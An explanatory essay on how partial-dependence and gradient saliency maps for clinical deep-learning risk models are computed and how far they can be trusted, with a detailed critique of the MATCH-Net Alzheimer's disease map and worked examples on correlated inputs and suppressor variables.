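# Saliency maps from partial-dependence slopes in clinical deep learning, and how far they can be trusted

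## Patient histories, risk networks and partial dependence

A saliency map scores each input of a predictive model by its influence on the prediction, and usually shows the score as a colour. The idea comes from image recognition, where the inputs are pixels. In medicine the inputs are often measurements that doctors repeat over months or years, so the map is a grid with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each visit. One colour marks cells where a higher value raises the predicted risk, and another marks cells where it lowers the risk.

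One way to fill the grid is with partial dependence, which summarises how a model's average prediction changes when a single input changes. Jarrett, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018) did this in *MATCH-Net* for a neural network that predicts Alzheimer's disease. A dark cell at the latest memory score does not by itself show that the network relies on that score, because the colour's meaning depends on how the cell's value was calculated. A doctor who sees the cell will probably conclude that the network does rely on the score, and may be right.

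### What a risk network takes in and returns

Studies that follow the same people over time produce longitudinal data. An invented patient with three visits might look like this:

| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory score (0 to 30, lower is worse) | 28 | 27 | 24 |
| Volume of the hippocampus (cm³) | 6.9 | missing | 6.4 |

The hippocampus is a brain region that memory depends on and that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Each measured quantity is a covariate, and one covariate at one visit is a cell. This patient has six cells, one of them empty because nobody did a scan at month 6.

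A risk network is a neural network that takes a patient's measurements and returns the probability of an event within a set time, such as a dementia diagnosis in the next two years. Its input is usually a run of recent visits, called a window, and the probability applies only to patients who have not yet had the event. This task differs from diagnosis. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) point out in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* that in diagnosis the disease is usually already there to be found.

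If a patient moves away after 18 months without dementia, her later outcome is unknown, and statisticians call her record censored. Jarrett and colleagues train their network on each patient only as far as the observations reach, so she counts as healthy for the 6-, 12- and 18-month risks and is left out of the 24-month risk. Counting her as someone who never fell ill would make the risks look too low. The researchers also assume, as is conventional, that leaving the study is unrelated to the eventual outcome. That may be optimistic, because dementia makes it harder to keep appointments.

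The empty cell must also be filled, because a network needs a number in every cell. Carry-forward imputation uses the patient's last recorded value, here 6.9. According to *Classification of postoperative surgical site infections from blood measurements with missing data* (2017), the weakness of this method is that it assumes nothing changes between one measurement and the next. For a shrinking hippocampus, the filled value is probably a little too high.

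Filling the gaps also loses information, because the filled table doesn't distinguish the copied 6.9 from the measured one. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) make this criticism of simple imputation in general. The usual remedy is a missing-value mask, a second grid of the same shape that marks the gaps. For the invented patient, the mask would be 0, 0, 0 in the memory row and 0, 1, 0 in the hippocampus row. Jarrett and colleagues also write 1 for a missing value, but Che and colleagues write 1 for an observed one.

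The mask can itself be a predictor, because doctors have reasons for ordering tests. In MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, Che and colleagues found a correlation between how often a variable went unmeasured and whether the patient died. A network that receives the mask can therefore base part of its prediction on the pattern of testing, and a saliency map that colours only the measurements leaves that part out.

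### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence as a way to look inside models too complicated to read directly. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, was mainly concerned with combinations of decision trees, but the recipe works for any model that turns inputs into a prediction, neural networks included. Choose one input and a value v. Write v into that input in every patient's record, leave everything else in the records as it is, run the model on all the altered records, and average the predictions:

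PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ F(v, the other inputs of patient i)

Here F is the predicted risk, n is the number of patients, and Σᵢ is the sum over all patients. Repeating the calculation for many values of v gives a curve.

Three patients are enough to do it by hand. To keep the arithmetic short, let each have one visit and two inputs, a memory score m and a hippocampal volume h, and let a simple formula stand in for the network:

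F(m, h) = 0.002 × (30 − m)² × (8 − h)

The formula gives a higher risk to people with lower scores and smaller volumes, and the risk stays between 0 and 1 for the values below, but the formula has no medical authority.

| Patient | m | h | Risk as recorded | Risk with m set to 25 | Risk with m set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 7 | 0.8% | 5% | 20% |
| B | 25 | 6 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| C | 20 | 5 | 60% | 15% | 60% |
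| Average | | | 23.6% | 10% | 40% |

So PD(25) is 10% and PD(20) is 40%. Lowering everyone's memory score from 25 to 20 raises the average predicted risk by 30 percentage points.

Only one record in each of the last two columns belongs to a real patient. The others are recombined records, made by putting a value from elsewhere into a real patient's record. Patient A with a memory score of 20, for example, would have a poor memory and a large hippocampus, and nobody in the data has both. Running a network on combinations unlike any in its training data is extrapolation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Model Interpretation* that when inputs correlate, the real records occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a flexible model may be unreliable in the rest. The partial dependence average includes those unreliable predictions along with the sound ones.

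This happens easily with a window of visits, because "the other inputs" include the same covariate at neighbouring visits. If we set the month-0 hippocampal volume of the invented patient from the first table to 5.0, the month-6 cell keeps its filled value of 6.9, although carry-forward imputation would have copied 5.0 into it. The mask still marks month 6 as missing, so no patient could produce this record.

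*Greedy Function Approximation* considers averaging only over patients who really have the value v. It explains that this average would reflect both the chosen input's role in the model and whatever else tends to accompany that value. In the example, only patient C has a score of 20, so the average over real patients at that score is 60%, while the partial dependence is 40%. The extra 20 points come from C's small hippocampus. Partial dependence removes this effect but requires recombined records.

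The average can still hide differences between patients. Friedman recommends it as a summary when the effect of the chosen input does not depend too strongly on the others. It fully describes that effect when the input's contribution is added to, or multiplied by, a term for the other inputs. The formula above is such a product, so the curve has the right shape for all three patients, even though the risk climbs three times as steeply for C as for A at any given score. But if a low score raised the risk for half the patients and lowered it equally for the other half, the curve would be flat even though the network was using the score for everyone.

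### Gradients, and how they relate to partial dependence

A gradient is the rate at which the prediction for a single record changes as one input changes slightly. For the formula above, the gradient with respect to the memory score is −0.004 × (30 − m) × (8 − h), which is −0.04 for patient B. Near B's actual values, each lost point of memory adds about 4 percentage points of risk.

A gradient describes the curve only near the patient's current score. Patient A's gradient is −0.8 percentage points per point of memory, but if A's score fell from 28 to 27, the predicted risk would rise by 1.0 percentage points, a quarter more than the gradient implies, because the curve steepens as the score falls. For this reason, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that analysts should report the actual change over a stated step instead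 of derivatives.

Gradients nevertheless became a standard way to explain neural networks, partly because a single backward pass through the network computes all the gradients for an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed them for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, where each pixel has a fixed weight whose size is a fair measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. To make the gradient saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel.

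Taking absolute values of the gradient discards its sign. On a clinical grid, the resulting map could show that the prediction is sensitive to the memory score without showing whether a low score raises or lowers the risk. A map of partial-dependence slopes keeps the sign. It is also based on a curve that summarises all patients, whereas a gradient map describes one patient.

The two are close relatives all the same. Partial dependence is an average of predictions, and the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. For a differentiable network, then,

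PD′(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [gradient of F at (v, the other inputs of patient i)]

where PD′(v) is the slope of the partial dependence curve at v. In words, the slope equals the average gradient over the recombined records in which the chosen input has the value v. In the example, setting the memory score to 25 gives gradients of −2, −4 and −6 percentage points per point of memory for A, B and C, with an average of −4. The curve itself is PD(m) = 0.004 × (30 − m)², and its slope at 25 is also −4. Liu and colleagues arrive at the same relation from the other direction. They write partial dependence as a running total of average gradients, accumulated from some low starting value up to v, and differentiating that total gives back the average gradient at v.

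A slope measured between two values is the average of PD′ over the interval between them. Networks often contain units whose response has a sharp corner, where the gradient does not exist, but a randomly chosen input will almost never fall exactly on such a corner.

A map of partial-dependence slopes is therefore a kind of gradient map that keeps the signs and averages the gradients over artificial patients. Evidence about gradient maps is relevant to it, but may not apply unchanged because of the averaging.

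Averaged over the real records, the gradient is −5.6 (−0.8 for A, −4 for B and −12 for C), compared with a partial-dependence slope of −4 at a score of 25. Part of the gap arises because each real patient's gradient is taken at their own score and not at 25. Averaging the partial-dependence slopes at the three actual scores gives about −4.5. The rest of the gap arises because the patient with the lowest score also has the smallest hippocampus, where the formula is steepest, and recombination breaks up that pairing.

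Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the average effect over real records matches the difference in partial dependence when the prediction is linear in the chosen input, which is seldom true of risk networks. A third option, accumulated local effects, averages gradients only over records whose real value is at or near v, then adds up these averages along the input's range. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) defines both this method and partial dependence, which differ in which records they average over. Both use the same network and the same gradients, so the "average effect" of a covariate is ambiguous unless the method is named.

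### What the network computes, what predicts and what causes

People use saliency maps to try to answer at least three questions: what the network computes, what predicts the outcome in the data, and what causes the disease. Partial dependence and gradients address the first. Even when a patient record is impossible, the output is what the network returns for it. Scholbeck and colleagues likewise note that effects based on extrapolation describe the model correctly but may reveal little about the process that produced the data.

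A network can leave a good predictor unused if another input carries the same information. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used American health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then explained the model with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each one adds as the inputs become known in different orders. One version breaks the link between known and unknown inputs, as partial dependence does, and it gave body mass index no credit. The other version preserves the correlations in the data, and it gave body mass index some credit. This is wrong as an account of the model, but quite reasonable as a description of what is informative about mortality.

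Chen and colleagues also show that the choice matters in practice. For a model of loan defaults, changing the inputs that the first version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk much faster than changing those that the second ranked highest. In a simulated search for genes that determine the response to a cancer drug, with 40 real causes among 1,000 genes, the second version found more of the causes. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, but the second version respects correlations and spreads the credit across the group.

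Shapley values also matter here because current clinical papers use them. *Application Progress of Machine Learning in Prognostic Prediction of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a review of models for patients who have had a blocked heart artery opened, describes combining tree-based models with SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values. The version of Shapley values that breaks correlations averages predictions over recombined records, and when only one input is known, that average is exactly the input's partial dependence. This version therefore has the same problem with artificial patients. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) says it "routinely evaluates feature combinations that never arise in practice".

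Saliency maps are even further from showing causation. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) define a feature's effect as the difference in the average outcome between setting that feature high and setting it low in the world, not just in the model's input. They then construct small systems in which predictive importance and causal effect disagree. In one, the outcome causes the feature, so the feature is an excellent predictor, but treating it would not change the outcome. Memory scores are partly like this, because coaching a patient through the test would raise the score without helping the hippocampus. In another system, a cause affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable. A model that has the intermediate variable can predict almost as well without the original cause, so the cause gets little predictive importance, although changing it would change the outcome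 a great deal.

Readers of clinical maps are likely to interpret them causally, and authors do too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the causal reading of such explanations a pervasive failure and lists examples from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Such a claim needs separate assumptions about how the data were generated, which a trained network does not supply.

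### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of what a network computes can be good in two different senses, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a clinical map mostly means how well it matches what clinicians already believe. A map of an Alzheimer's network with dark cells for memory and the hippocampus will look right to a neurologist even if the network relies on something else.

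Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. If the experts already knew how the network worked, they would not need the explanation. Even if an explanation helps people make better decisions, that does not prove it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, but the maps would show nothing about how the classifier works. A faithful map of a network that has learned something foolish should also look foolish, so a reviewer who rejects odd-looking maps would reject it.

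They regard perfect faithfulness as out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. A risk network's map could then be good enough for patients with regular visits and complete scans, but misleading for those whose records are mostly carried-forward values.

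## The Alzheimer's disease map from MATCH-Net

More than a third of the brain volumes used for the MATCH-Net map are copied from other visits. Jarrett and colleagues trained the network on data from 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that follows older volunteers with brain scans and memory tests. They sorted the measurements into half-year steps, which moved the average measurement by only four days because the visits were already about half a year apart.

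The event is the first stable diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. ADNI's doctors also record provisional diagnoses when a patient seems to be moving from one stage to the next, but these are unreliable. Fewer than half of the provisional dementia diagnoses were followed by a stable one at the next step, and almost a quarter were never followed by one while the patient was under observation. The event occurred in 243 patients (14%). The network makes a new prediction at every step, and few steps fall shortly before a diagnosis, so only about 2% of the windows are positive for any one prediction.

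The researchers kept only covariates with less than half of their values missing. That left 18 numeric ones, such as age, brain volumes and test scores, and 4 categorical ones, such as gender. The cognitive tests are missing 30 to 31% of their values and the brain volumes 38 to 49%. The diagnosis is also missing at 30% of the time steps, so most of the gaps in the tests are probably steps when the patient did not visit. Each column of the map therefore represents a date on a half-yearly calendar, whether or not the patient visited then.

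Carry-forward imputation fills these gaps, but it cannot fill the steps before a patient joined the study. The network's window is five steps long, so at the first visit four of the five columns are empty. Jarrett and colleagues fill them by copying the first values backwards. If a patient's last window ends eighteen months after the first visit, all of that patient's windows contain such copies. The copies are always in the early columns, where the map's most interesting result appears.

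### The network and its accuracy

A convolution is a small set of weights, called a filter, that slides along the time axis, multiplies successive measurements by its weights and adds the results. A filter with weights −1 and 1 on two successive memory scores returns the change between them, and a filter with weights ½ and ½ returns their average. Training sets the weights. MATCH-Net has one stream of convolutions for the measurements and a smaller one for the missing-value mask, and after each layer it joins the outputs of the mask stream to those of the measurement stream. Fully connected layers then combine the outputs into five risks, for the next 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years.

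To find out what the convolutions contribute, the researchers trained two simpler networks on the same five-step windows, both without the mask. One was convolutional and the other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit has its own weight for every cell. A perceptron can also compute changes over time, by giving one visit a weight of −1 and the next a weight of 1. Convolutions only make such patterns easier to learn, because they use the same few weights at every position. If the two networks' maps differ, the reason is what the networks happened to learn in training rather than what they can express.

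The main measure of accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged windows that precede a diagnosis, and recall is the share of positive windows that the network flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.02 here because that is the share of windows that are positive.

| Prediction horizon | AUPRC with convolutions | AUPRC without convolutions |
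|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 0.580 ± 0.066 | 0.500 ± 0.066 |
| 1 year | 0.505 ± 0.065 | 0.447 ± 0.056 |
| 1.5 years | 0.367 ± 0.063 | 0.354 ± 0.061 |
| 2 years | 0.380 ± 0.052 | 0.364 ± 0.054 |
| 2.5 years | 0.381 ± 0.085 | 0.371 ± 0.084 |

The figures come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves once as the test set. Jarrett and colleagues do not define the plus-or-minus values, which are presumably standard deviations across the folds. Each test set contains only about 49 patients who develop the disease, so a wide spread is unsurprising.

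The paper reports an average gain of 9% from convolutions, but most of it comes from the first year. After that, the two networks score within 0.02 of each other. Even the half-year lead of 0.080 is not much larger than the spread. Although the spreads overlap, one network could still be better in every fold if both scores rise and fall together, but the paper gives no fold-by-fold results. It marks which competitors differ significantly from the full MATCH-Net, which scores 0.594 at half a year, and does not mark the perceptron with the five-step window at any horizon. An advantage from convolutions is plausible, but five folds do not establish it.

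Some less prominent choices matter about as much. Without oversampling of positive windows, extra positive labels and a penalty on large weights, MATCH-Net's half-year AUPRC falls from 0.594 to 0.493. Any of these choices could also change the map. The penalty is the most likely to do so, because it affects how a network divides weight among near-identical inputs such as neighbouring visits.

### From Equation 6 to a coloured cell

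The map starts from the sixth equation in the paper, which adapts Friedman's partial dependence to windows of visits. In simplified notation it is

PD(x) ≈ (1/M) × Σᵢ Σₜ F(x, the other covariates of patient i in the window ending at t)

Here x stands for the values of the chosen covariate, F is the predicted risk, and the two sums run over all patients and all steps at which a window can end. M is the number of these windows. Jarrett and colleagues evaluate the formula at the covariate's values in the data and estimate the slope of the result, which is the covariate's influence. Repeating this for the other covariates and steps gives the grid of cells they call an average saliency map.

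The printed equation is a little loose. On its right-hand side, the chosen covariate has the same running time index as all the others, so read literally, the equation leaves every record unchanged. The average would then be a single number, with no slope to estimate. The intention is clear enough, though, because the left-hand side is an average over the other covariates only. *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* (2023) gives a tighter definition, replacing the chosen feature with a constant in every record and producing a separate curve for each future time.

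Because the map averages over windows instead of patients, someone followed for eight years counts about eight times as much as someone followed for one. Most windows also belong to people who are nowhere near a diagnosis and whose predicted risks are close to zero. If the outputs pass through a logistic curve, as outputs trained in this way normally do, the same small change in log-odds moves a risk of 50% about 25 times as far as a risk of 1%. The slope in a cell may therefore mainly reflect the minority of altered records with middling risks. Its size in percentage points is also unreliable, because oversampling positive windows during training usually inflates the predicted risks.

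### What the recipe leaves open

Redrawing the map from the 2018 paper would require guessing at several steps. The largest guess is how to calculate each cell, because x in Equation 6 is the covariate's whole row of five numbers in the window, while the map needs a separate slope for each number.

One approach is to change a single cell and leave the other four unchanged. Suppose a patient's scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, are 28, 28, 27, 27 and 26. Changing the second score to 18 creates a record of a patient who loses ten points in half a year and regains nine in the next. Few real patients do that, so the prediction for this record is an extrapolation.

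Another solution is to copy whole rows from one patient to another, then fit the average prediction to all five values together. Every row would then be a real patient's history, possibly with gaps filled in, though it could still be inconsistent with the other memory tests in the same record. Fitting the average prediction to one visit at a time would work poorly because people with low early scores mostly have low late scores too, so the early visit's fit would include the late visit's effect. The map's negative early cells make it unlikely that the researchers did this. They probably changed single cells, because they do that for the final visit in the paper's appendix.

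The slope can also be calculated in more than one way. In the three-patient example from the previous section, the partial dependence of risk on the memory score is a curve that passes through 40% at a score of 20, 10% at 25 and 1.6% at 28. A least-squares line through those points has a slope of −4.9 percentage points per point of memory score. A line from the first point to the last has a slope of −4.8, and the average of the curve's slopes at the three scores is −4.5. These values are close because the curve only falls. For a curve that falls and then rises, the methods could give slopes with different signs.

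The fitting method matters more when the data contain extreme values. The smallest intracranial volume in Jarrett and colleagues' data summary is about 290 cubic millimetres, against an average of 1.5 million. This must be a recording error, because it is smaller than the smallest hippocampus in the same summary. It lies almost nine standard deviations below the mean, so a straight line fitted to values present in the data would tilt towards it unless it was removed first. The units of the slopes are also uncertain. The researchers rescale every covariate by its standard deviation before training, so a slope probably gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, which is about 4 points on the Mini-Mental State or 1.2 cm³ of hippocampus. The paper does not confirm this.

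A separate problem is that Equation 6 covers only the measurements, not the missing-value mask. Suppose a step has no brain scan, and a hippocampal volume of 5.0 cm³ is written into its empty cell. If the mask still marks the cell as missing, the network may discount the 5.0, because the mask is partly there to help it distinguish real measurements from filled-in ones. If the mask is changed to "measured", the record contains a scan that never took place. The choice affects nearly half of the hippocampus cells. If the network does discount values marked as missing, leaving the mask unchanged would make scans look less influential than they are when a doctor has actually ordered one.

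The map also leaves out the mask's influence, although *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis* (He, 2023) describes learning from patterns of missing data as one of MATCH-Net's two main ideas, alongside temporal convolutions.

MATCH-Net returns five risks, one for each horizon, and neither the text nor the map's caption specifies which one the slopes describe. The slopes may be averages over all five. A covariate can have opposite effects at different horizons, as in a simulated example from *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025), where people with high values of one feature survive better at first and worse later. The average slope for such a feature could be close to zero even if every individual prediction depended on it.

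The paper also gives no error bars for the map, although they could have been computed from the five or more versions of each network that cross-validation trains. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a pale negative cell has the same sign in every version or is the average of, say, three negative slopes and two positive ones.

### Worse early values and lower risk

The map compares networks with and without convolutions. In the network without them, a worse value at any step almost always raises the predicted risk. Worse values include a lower memory score, a smaller hippocampus and larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen as the brain shrinks. With convolutions, worse values at the early steps may lower the predicted risk. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that convolutions may help a network respond to relative movements, such as a sudden decline, as well as to levels.

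The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose two people both score 24 today, but one scored 29 two years ago and the other has scored 24 all along. A network that responds to decline gives the first person a higher risk. Lowering that person's old score from 29 to 24 removes the decline and the extra risk, so the early cell is negative.

The reverse inference, from a negative early cell to a network that has learned about decline, is harder to justify. Scores at neighbouring visits are so similar that training may barely determine how a network divides its weight among them, and opposite signs can then arise with little effect on accuracy. The copied values make this worse. The map is built by making a covariate's five values differ, but in a new patient's window they are all identical, so the window contains no information about how the risk should change when they differ.

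The two networks being compared may also differ in more than their use of convolutions. If the convolutional map comes from the full MATCH-Net, that network also has the mask, which the perceptron lacks.

The paper's interpretation may still be correct. A neurologist would find it sensible, since somebody who is getting worse quickly is a greater worry than somebody who has always scored low. That makes it plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it doesn't show that the network works this way on real patients.

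### Changing the last value, or all of them

The paper's appendix has two further pieces of evidence. The more direct is a set of plots that vary one covariate in two ways. The researchers change either only the final value in the window, which imitates a sudden change, or all five values together, which imitates a patient at a different level. They average the responses over many runs of the network with randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

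For several covariates, the convolutional network responds more strongly to the change in the final value alone. The appendix gives as examples the Mini-Mental State and the Clinical Dementia Rating, a clinician's score of how far dementia affects daily life. The multilayer perceptron doesn't respond this way for any covariate. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that, for certain covariates, the convolutional network predicts a worse outcome for a patient who has suddenly declined than for one who has scored just as poorly all along.

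Much of what these plots show is already in the map. For small changes, the effect of moving all five values together is the sum of the five cells. Suppose a score one point worse changes the risk by −1, 0, −1, 1 and 5 percentage points, from the oldest step to the newest. Changing only the last value adds 5 points, and changing all five adds 4. Changing the last value alone raises the risk more than changing all five exactly when the four earlier cells add up to less than zero. The plots therefore repeat the sign pattern of the map, for the same kind of network and the same way of altering records.

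The tests on altered records cover large changes as well as slopes, and they show that for these covariates the negative early cells outweigh any positive ones. The version that changes all the values is also easier to believe than a single-cell slope. If it gives the covariate the same value at every step, the row is flat, and flat rows are common in data with so many copied values. The other version contains the doubtful records. A Mini-Mental State score rarely drops from 29 to 15 in half a year, so the strong response to such a drop might be partly extrapolation. The perceptron's different response to the same kind of alteration does not show whether it is, because two networks can extrapolate differently from the same data.

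The appendix also follows one randomly chosen patient through the study. After seven years of normal results, the predicted risk for the next 30 months was below 10%. Two visits later it was over 50%, and the patient was diagnosed in the tenth year. The researchers offer this as an example of how a clinic might use the network. It would be weak evidence that the network responds to decline, because a patient whose scores have just fallen also has low scores, and a network that used only the current scores would raise the predicted risk too.

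### A network trained on differences

The other evidence comes from a recurrent network, which processes the visits in order and keeps a running internal state. Jarrett and colleagues trained one version on the measurements and another only on the differences between successive measurements. They also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a network ranks a random positive window above a random negative one.

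| Prediction horizon | AUPRC, differences | AUPRC, levels | AUROC, differences | AUROC, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 0.494 | 0.464 | 0.913 | 0.949 |
| 1 year | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.830 | 0.930 |
| 1.5 years | 0.213 | 0.340 | 0.700 | 0.891 |
| 2 years | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.712 | 0.901 |
| 2.5 years | 0.217 | 0.365 | 0.708 | 0.883 |

The researchers take the half-year result as a sign that relative movements are highly informative. They compare it with a conventional statistical model of levels, which has an AUPRC of 0.473 at that horizon and the same AUROC of 0.913. The network does strikingly well without access to anyone's actual scores, but its lead in AUPRC is small. It beats the network trained on levels by only 0.030, which is less than the spread across folds for either network (0.057 when trained on differences and 0.079 when trained on levels).

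In the half-year row, the network that receives only differences has a higher AUPRC but a lower AUROC. This is because AUPRC depends heavily on the top of the ranking, while AUROC counts all of it. The network can put people in steep decline at the top, but it ranks everybody else badly because it cannot distinguish a steady score of 29 from a steady score of 20. This weakness dominates at longer horizons. At 2.5 years its AUPRC is 0.217 against 0.365, presumably because many people who will fall ill by then already have low scores that have not started to drop sharply.

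Part of the half-year success may also come from gaps in the data. Brain volumes almost never repeat exactly, so a difference of zero nearly always marks a value copied to fill a gap. The differences therefore contain much of the information in the mask, including which patients had recent scans.

More importantly, the experiment tested a different network. It shows that recent change helps to predict the disease in these patients, at least in the short term. Learning about decline could therefore help a convolutional network, which makes the authors' reading of the map more believable, but the experiment is not evidence that MATCH-Net did learn it. The map is meant to show what the network computes, which the previous section distinguished from what predicts the outcome.

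### Checks on the map, then and since

Jarrett and colleagues tested MATCH-Net's predictions carefully, using five folds, comparisons with several competing models and an analysis of where each gain came from. The 2018 paper has no comparable test of the map. It includes no deletion test, no trial on synthetic data with a known answer, and no randomization test, which would scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes. The appendix plots come closest to a check, but they use the same method as the map.

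The same three researchers published a journal version of the work, *Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*. *tdCoxSNN* (2023), a paper on another network for repeated predictions, dates it to 2019. The journal version may include some of the details missing from the 2018 account.

By then, *Relaxed Parameter Sharing* (2019) had used a different kind of check on recurrent networks that predict outcomes such as shock and death in hospital. It first ranked the covariates by their gradients, but warned that gradients capture only local effects. It then shuffled each covariate among the test patients, one time period at a time, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. For deaths in hospital, respiratory rate mattered most at first, and temperature became more important later.

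Shuffling also creates recombined records, and a loss of accuracy does not show the direction of an effect, so shuffling could not confirm that worse early scores lower the predicted risk. It would still be useful alongside the MATCH-Net map. If shuffling the early scores barely reduced the convolutional network's accuracy, the negative early cells in its map would reflect a minor feature of its predictions, however dark their colour.

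The closest recent work applies a known-answer test to other models. In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) use Shapley values to score each covariate in each time interval. In their simulated data, a hidden risk varies with the step-to-step changes in two of five measured series, which is close to the situation Jarrett and colleagues have in mind. Nguyen and Guilloux applied their method to three survival models trained on these data. For the most accurate model, the explanation identified the right series and both their early and recent influence. For the recurrent network that Lee, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019) introduced in *Dynamic-DeepHit*, it identified the most influential series but put more weight on recent values. For the third model, it spread the importance more widely. Nguyen and Guilloux add that when a model predicts poorly, it is unclear whether the fault lies in the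 model, the explanation or both.

Their results on real patients are more relevant to MATCH-Net. On records of people with breast cancer, the three models were about equally accurate, but their explanations differed substantially. One gave most weight to early and recent measurements, another mostly to recent ones, and the third was fairly even over time. So models trained on the same patients can be similarly accurate but produce quite different maps. The contrast between MATCH-Net's maps with and without convolutions could be another example, and training both networks repeatedly would show whether the contrast is consistent.

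In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux take absolute values when they turn Shapley values into importance scores, so the scores cannot show whether an early measurement raises or lowers the risk. They also warn that their method can create unrealistic records when covariates depend strongly on one another, as successive memory scores do.

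## A two-visit example of what correlated measurements do to the slopes

The MATCH-Net map has cells in which a worse early score lowers the predicted risk. A two-visit example with a one-line formula reproduces this pattern and lets us calculate the slopes exactly.

Let x1 be a patient's score on some test at an earlier visit and x2 the score on the same test at a later one. Higher is worse. Each score counts standard deviations from the average, so an average patient scores 0. The two scores follow a joint bell curve and have a correlation of 0.95. The predicted risk is

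risk = 0.10 + 0.02 × x2 + 0.03 × (x2 − x1)

Each unit of the latest score adds 2 percentage points, and each unit of worsening since the earlier visit adds another 3. Collecting the terms gives

risk = 0.10 − 0.03 × x1 + 0.05 × x2

A linear formula has the same gradient for every record, so the partial-dependence slopes equal the gradients. A map would show −0.03 at the earlier visit and +0.05 at the later one. Yet patients with worse early scores have higher predicted risks on average:

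| Comparison | Calculation | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise only the earlier score by 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Raise only the later score by 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Raise both scores by 1 | −3 + 5 | +2 |
| Compare patients whose earlier scores differ by 1 | −3 + 5 × 0.95 | +1.75 |

The last row differs from the first because real patients with a high earlier score usually have a high later score too. Each extra point on the earlier score comes with an average of 0.95 more on the later one, which adds 4.75 points, more than the 3 that the formula subtracts.

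The −3 is just as correct. Among three patients who all score 1 at the later visit, the one who went from 0 to 1 has a risk of 15%, the one who stayed at 1 has a risk of 12%, and the one who improved from 2 to 1 has a risk of 9%. A doctor comparing patients with the same latest score therefore needs the −3, while a doctor who has seen only the earlier results needs the +1.75. The +2 describes the gap between two stable patients at different levels. The negative cell does not mean that people with poor early scores are safer than other people.

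In this formula, the two answers have opposite signs only when the correlation is above 0.6, which makes the average difference between patients, −3 + 5 × (correlation), positive. The correlation between successive scores on the same test can easily exceed 0.6.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is an input that improves a prediction by cancelling something unwanted in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who took the size of a weight as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude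 that both channels contain it equally.

The weights can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the other only 0.04. The best classifier gives the nearly uncorrelated channel twice the weight of the other, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. Haufe and colleagues also describe a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus. The change is informative, so both periods may get large weights, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the brain was responding before the stimulus arrived.

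An earlier clinic visit works much the same way. Someone with little schooling may score badly on a memory test throughout life without any disease. The earlier score partly measures what is normal for that person, so subtracting it from the later score leaves the decline. The earlier score still correlates with the risk, so it isn't a pure suppressor. It would be one at a correlation of exactly 0.6, where the average difference between patients is zero.

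*cc-Shapley* (2026) connects suppression with collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and learning its value can make unrelated causes informative about each other. The later score is a collider because it depends on both disease and lifelong ability. If a doctor knows the later score is bad, a bad earlier score makes low lifelong ability a more likely explanation and disease a less likely one.

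Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the partial dependence of a pure suppressor exactly. Their informative input is the outcome plus noise, and their suppressor is only noise. If the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear classifier has these partial-dependence slopes:

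slope of the informative input = α

slope of the suppressor = −α × c × s₁ / s₂

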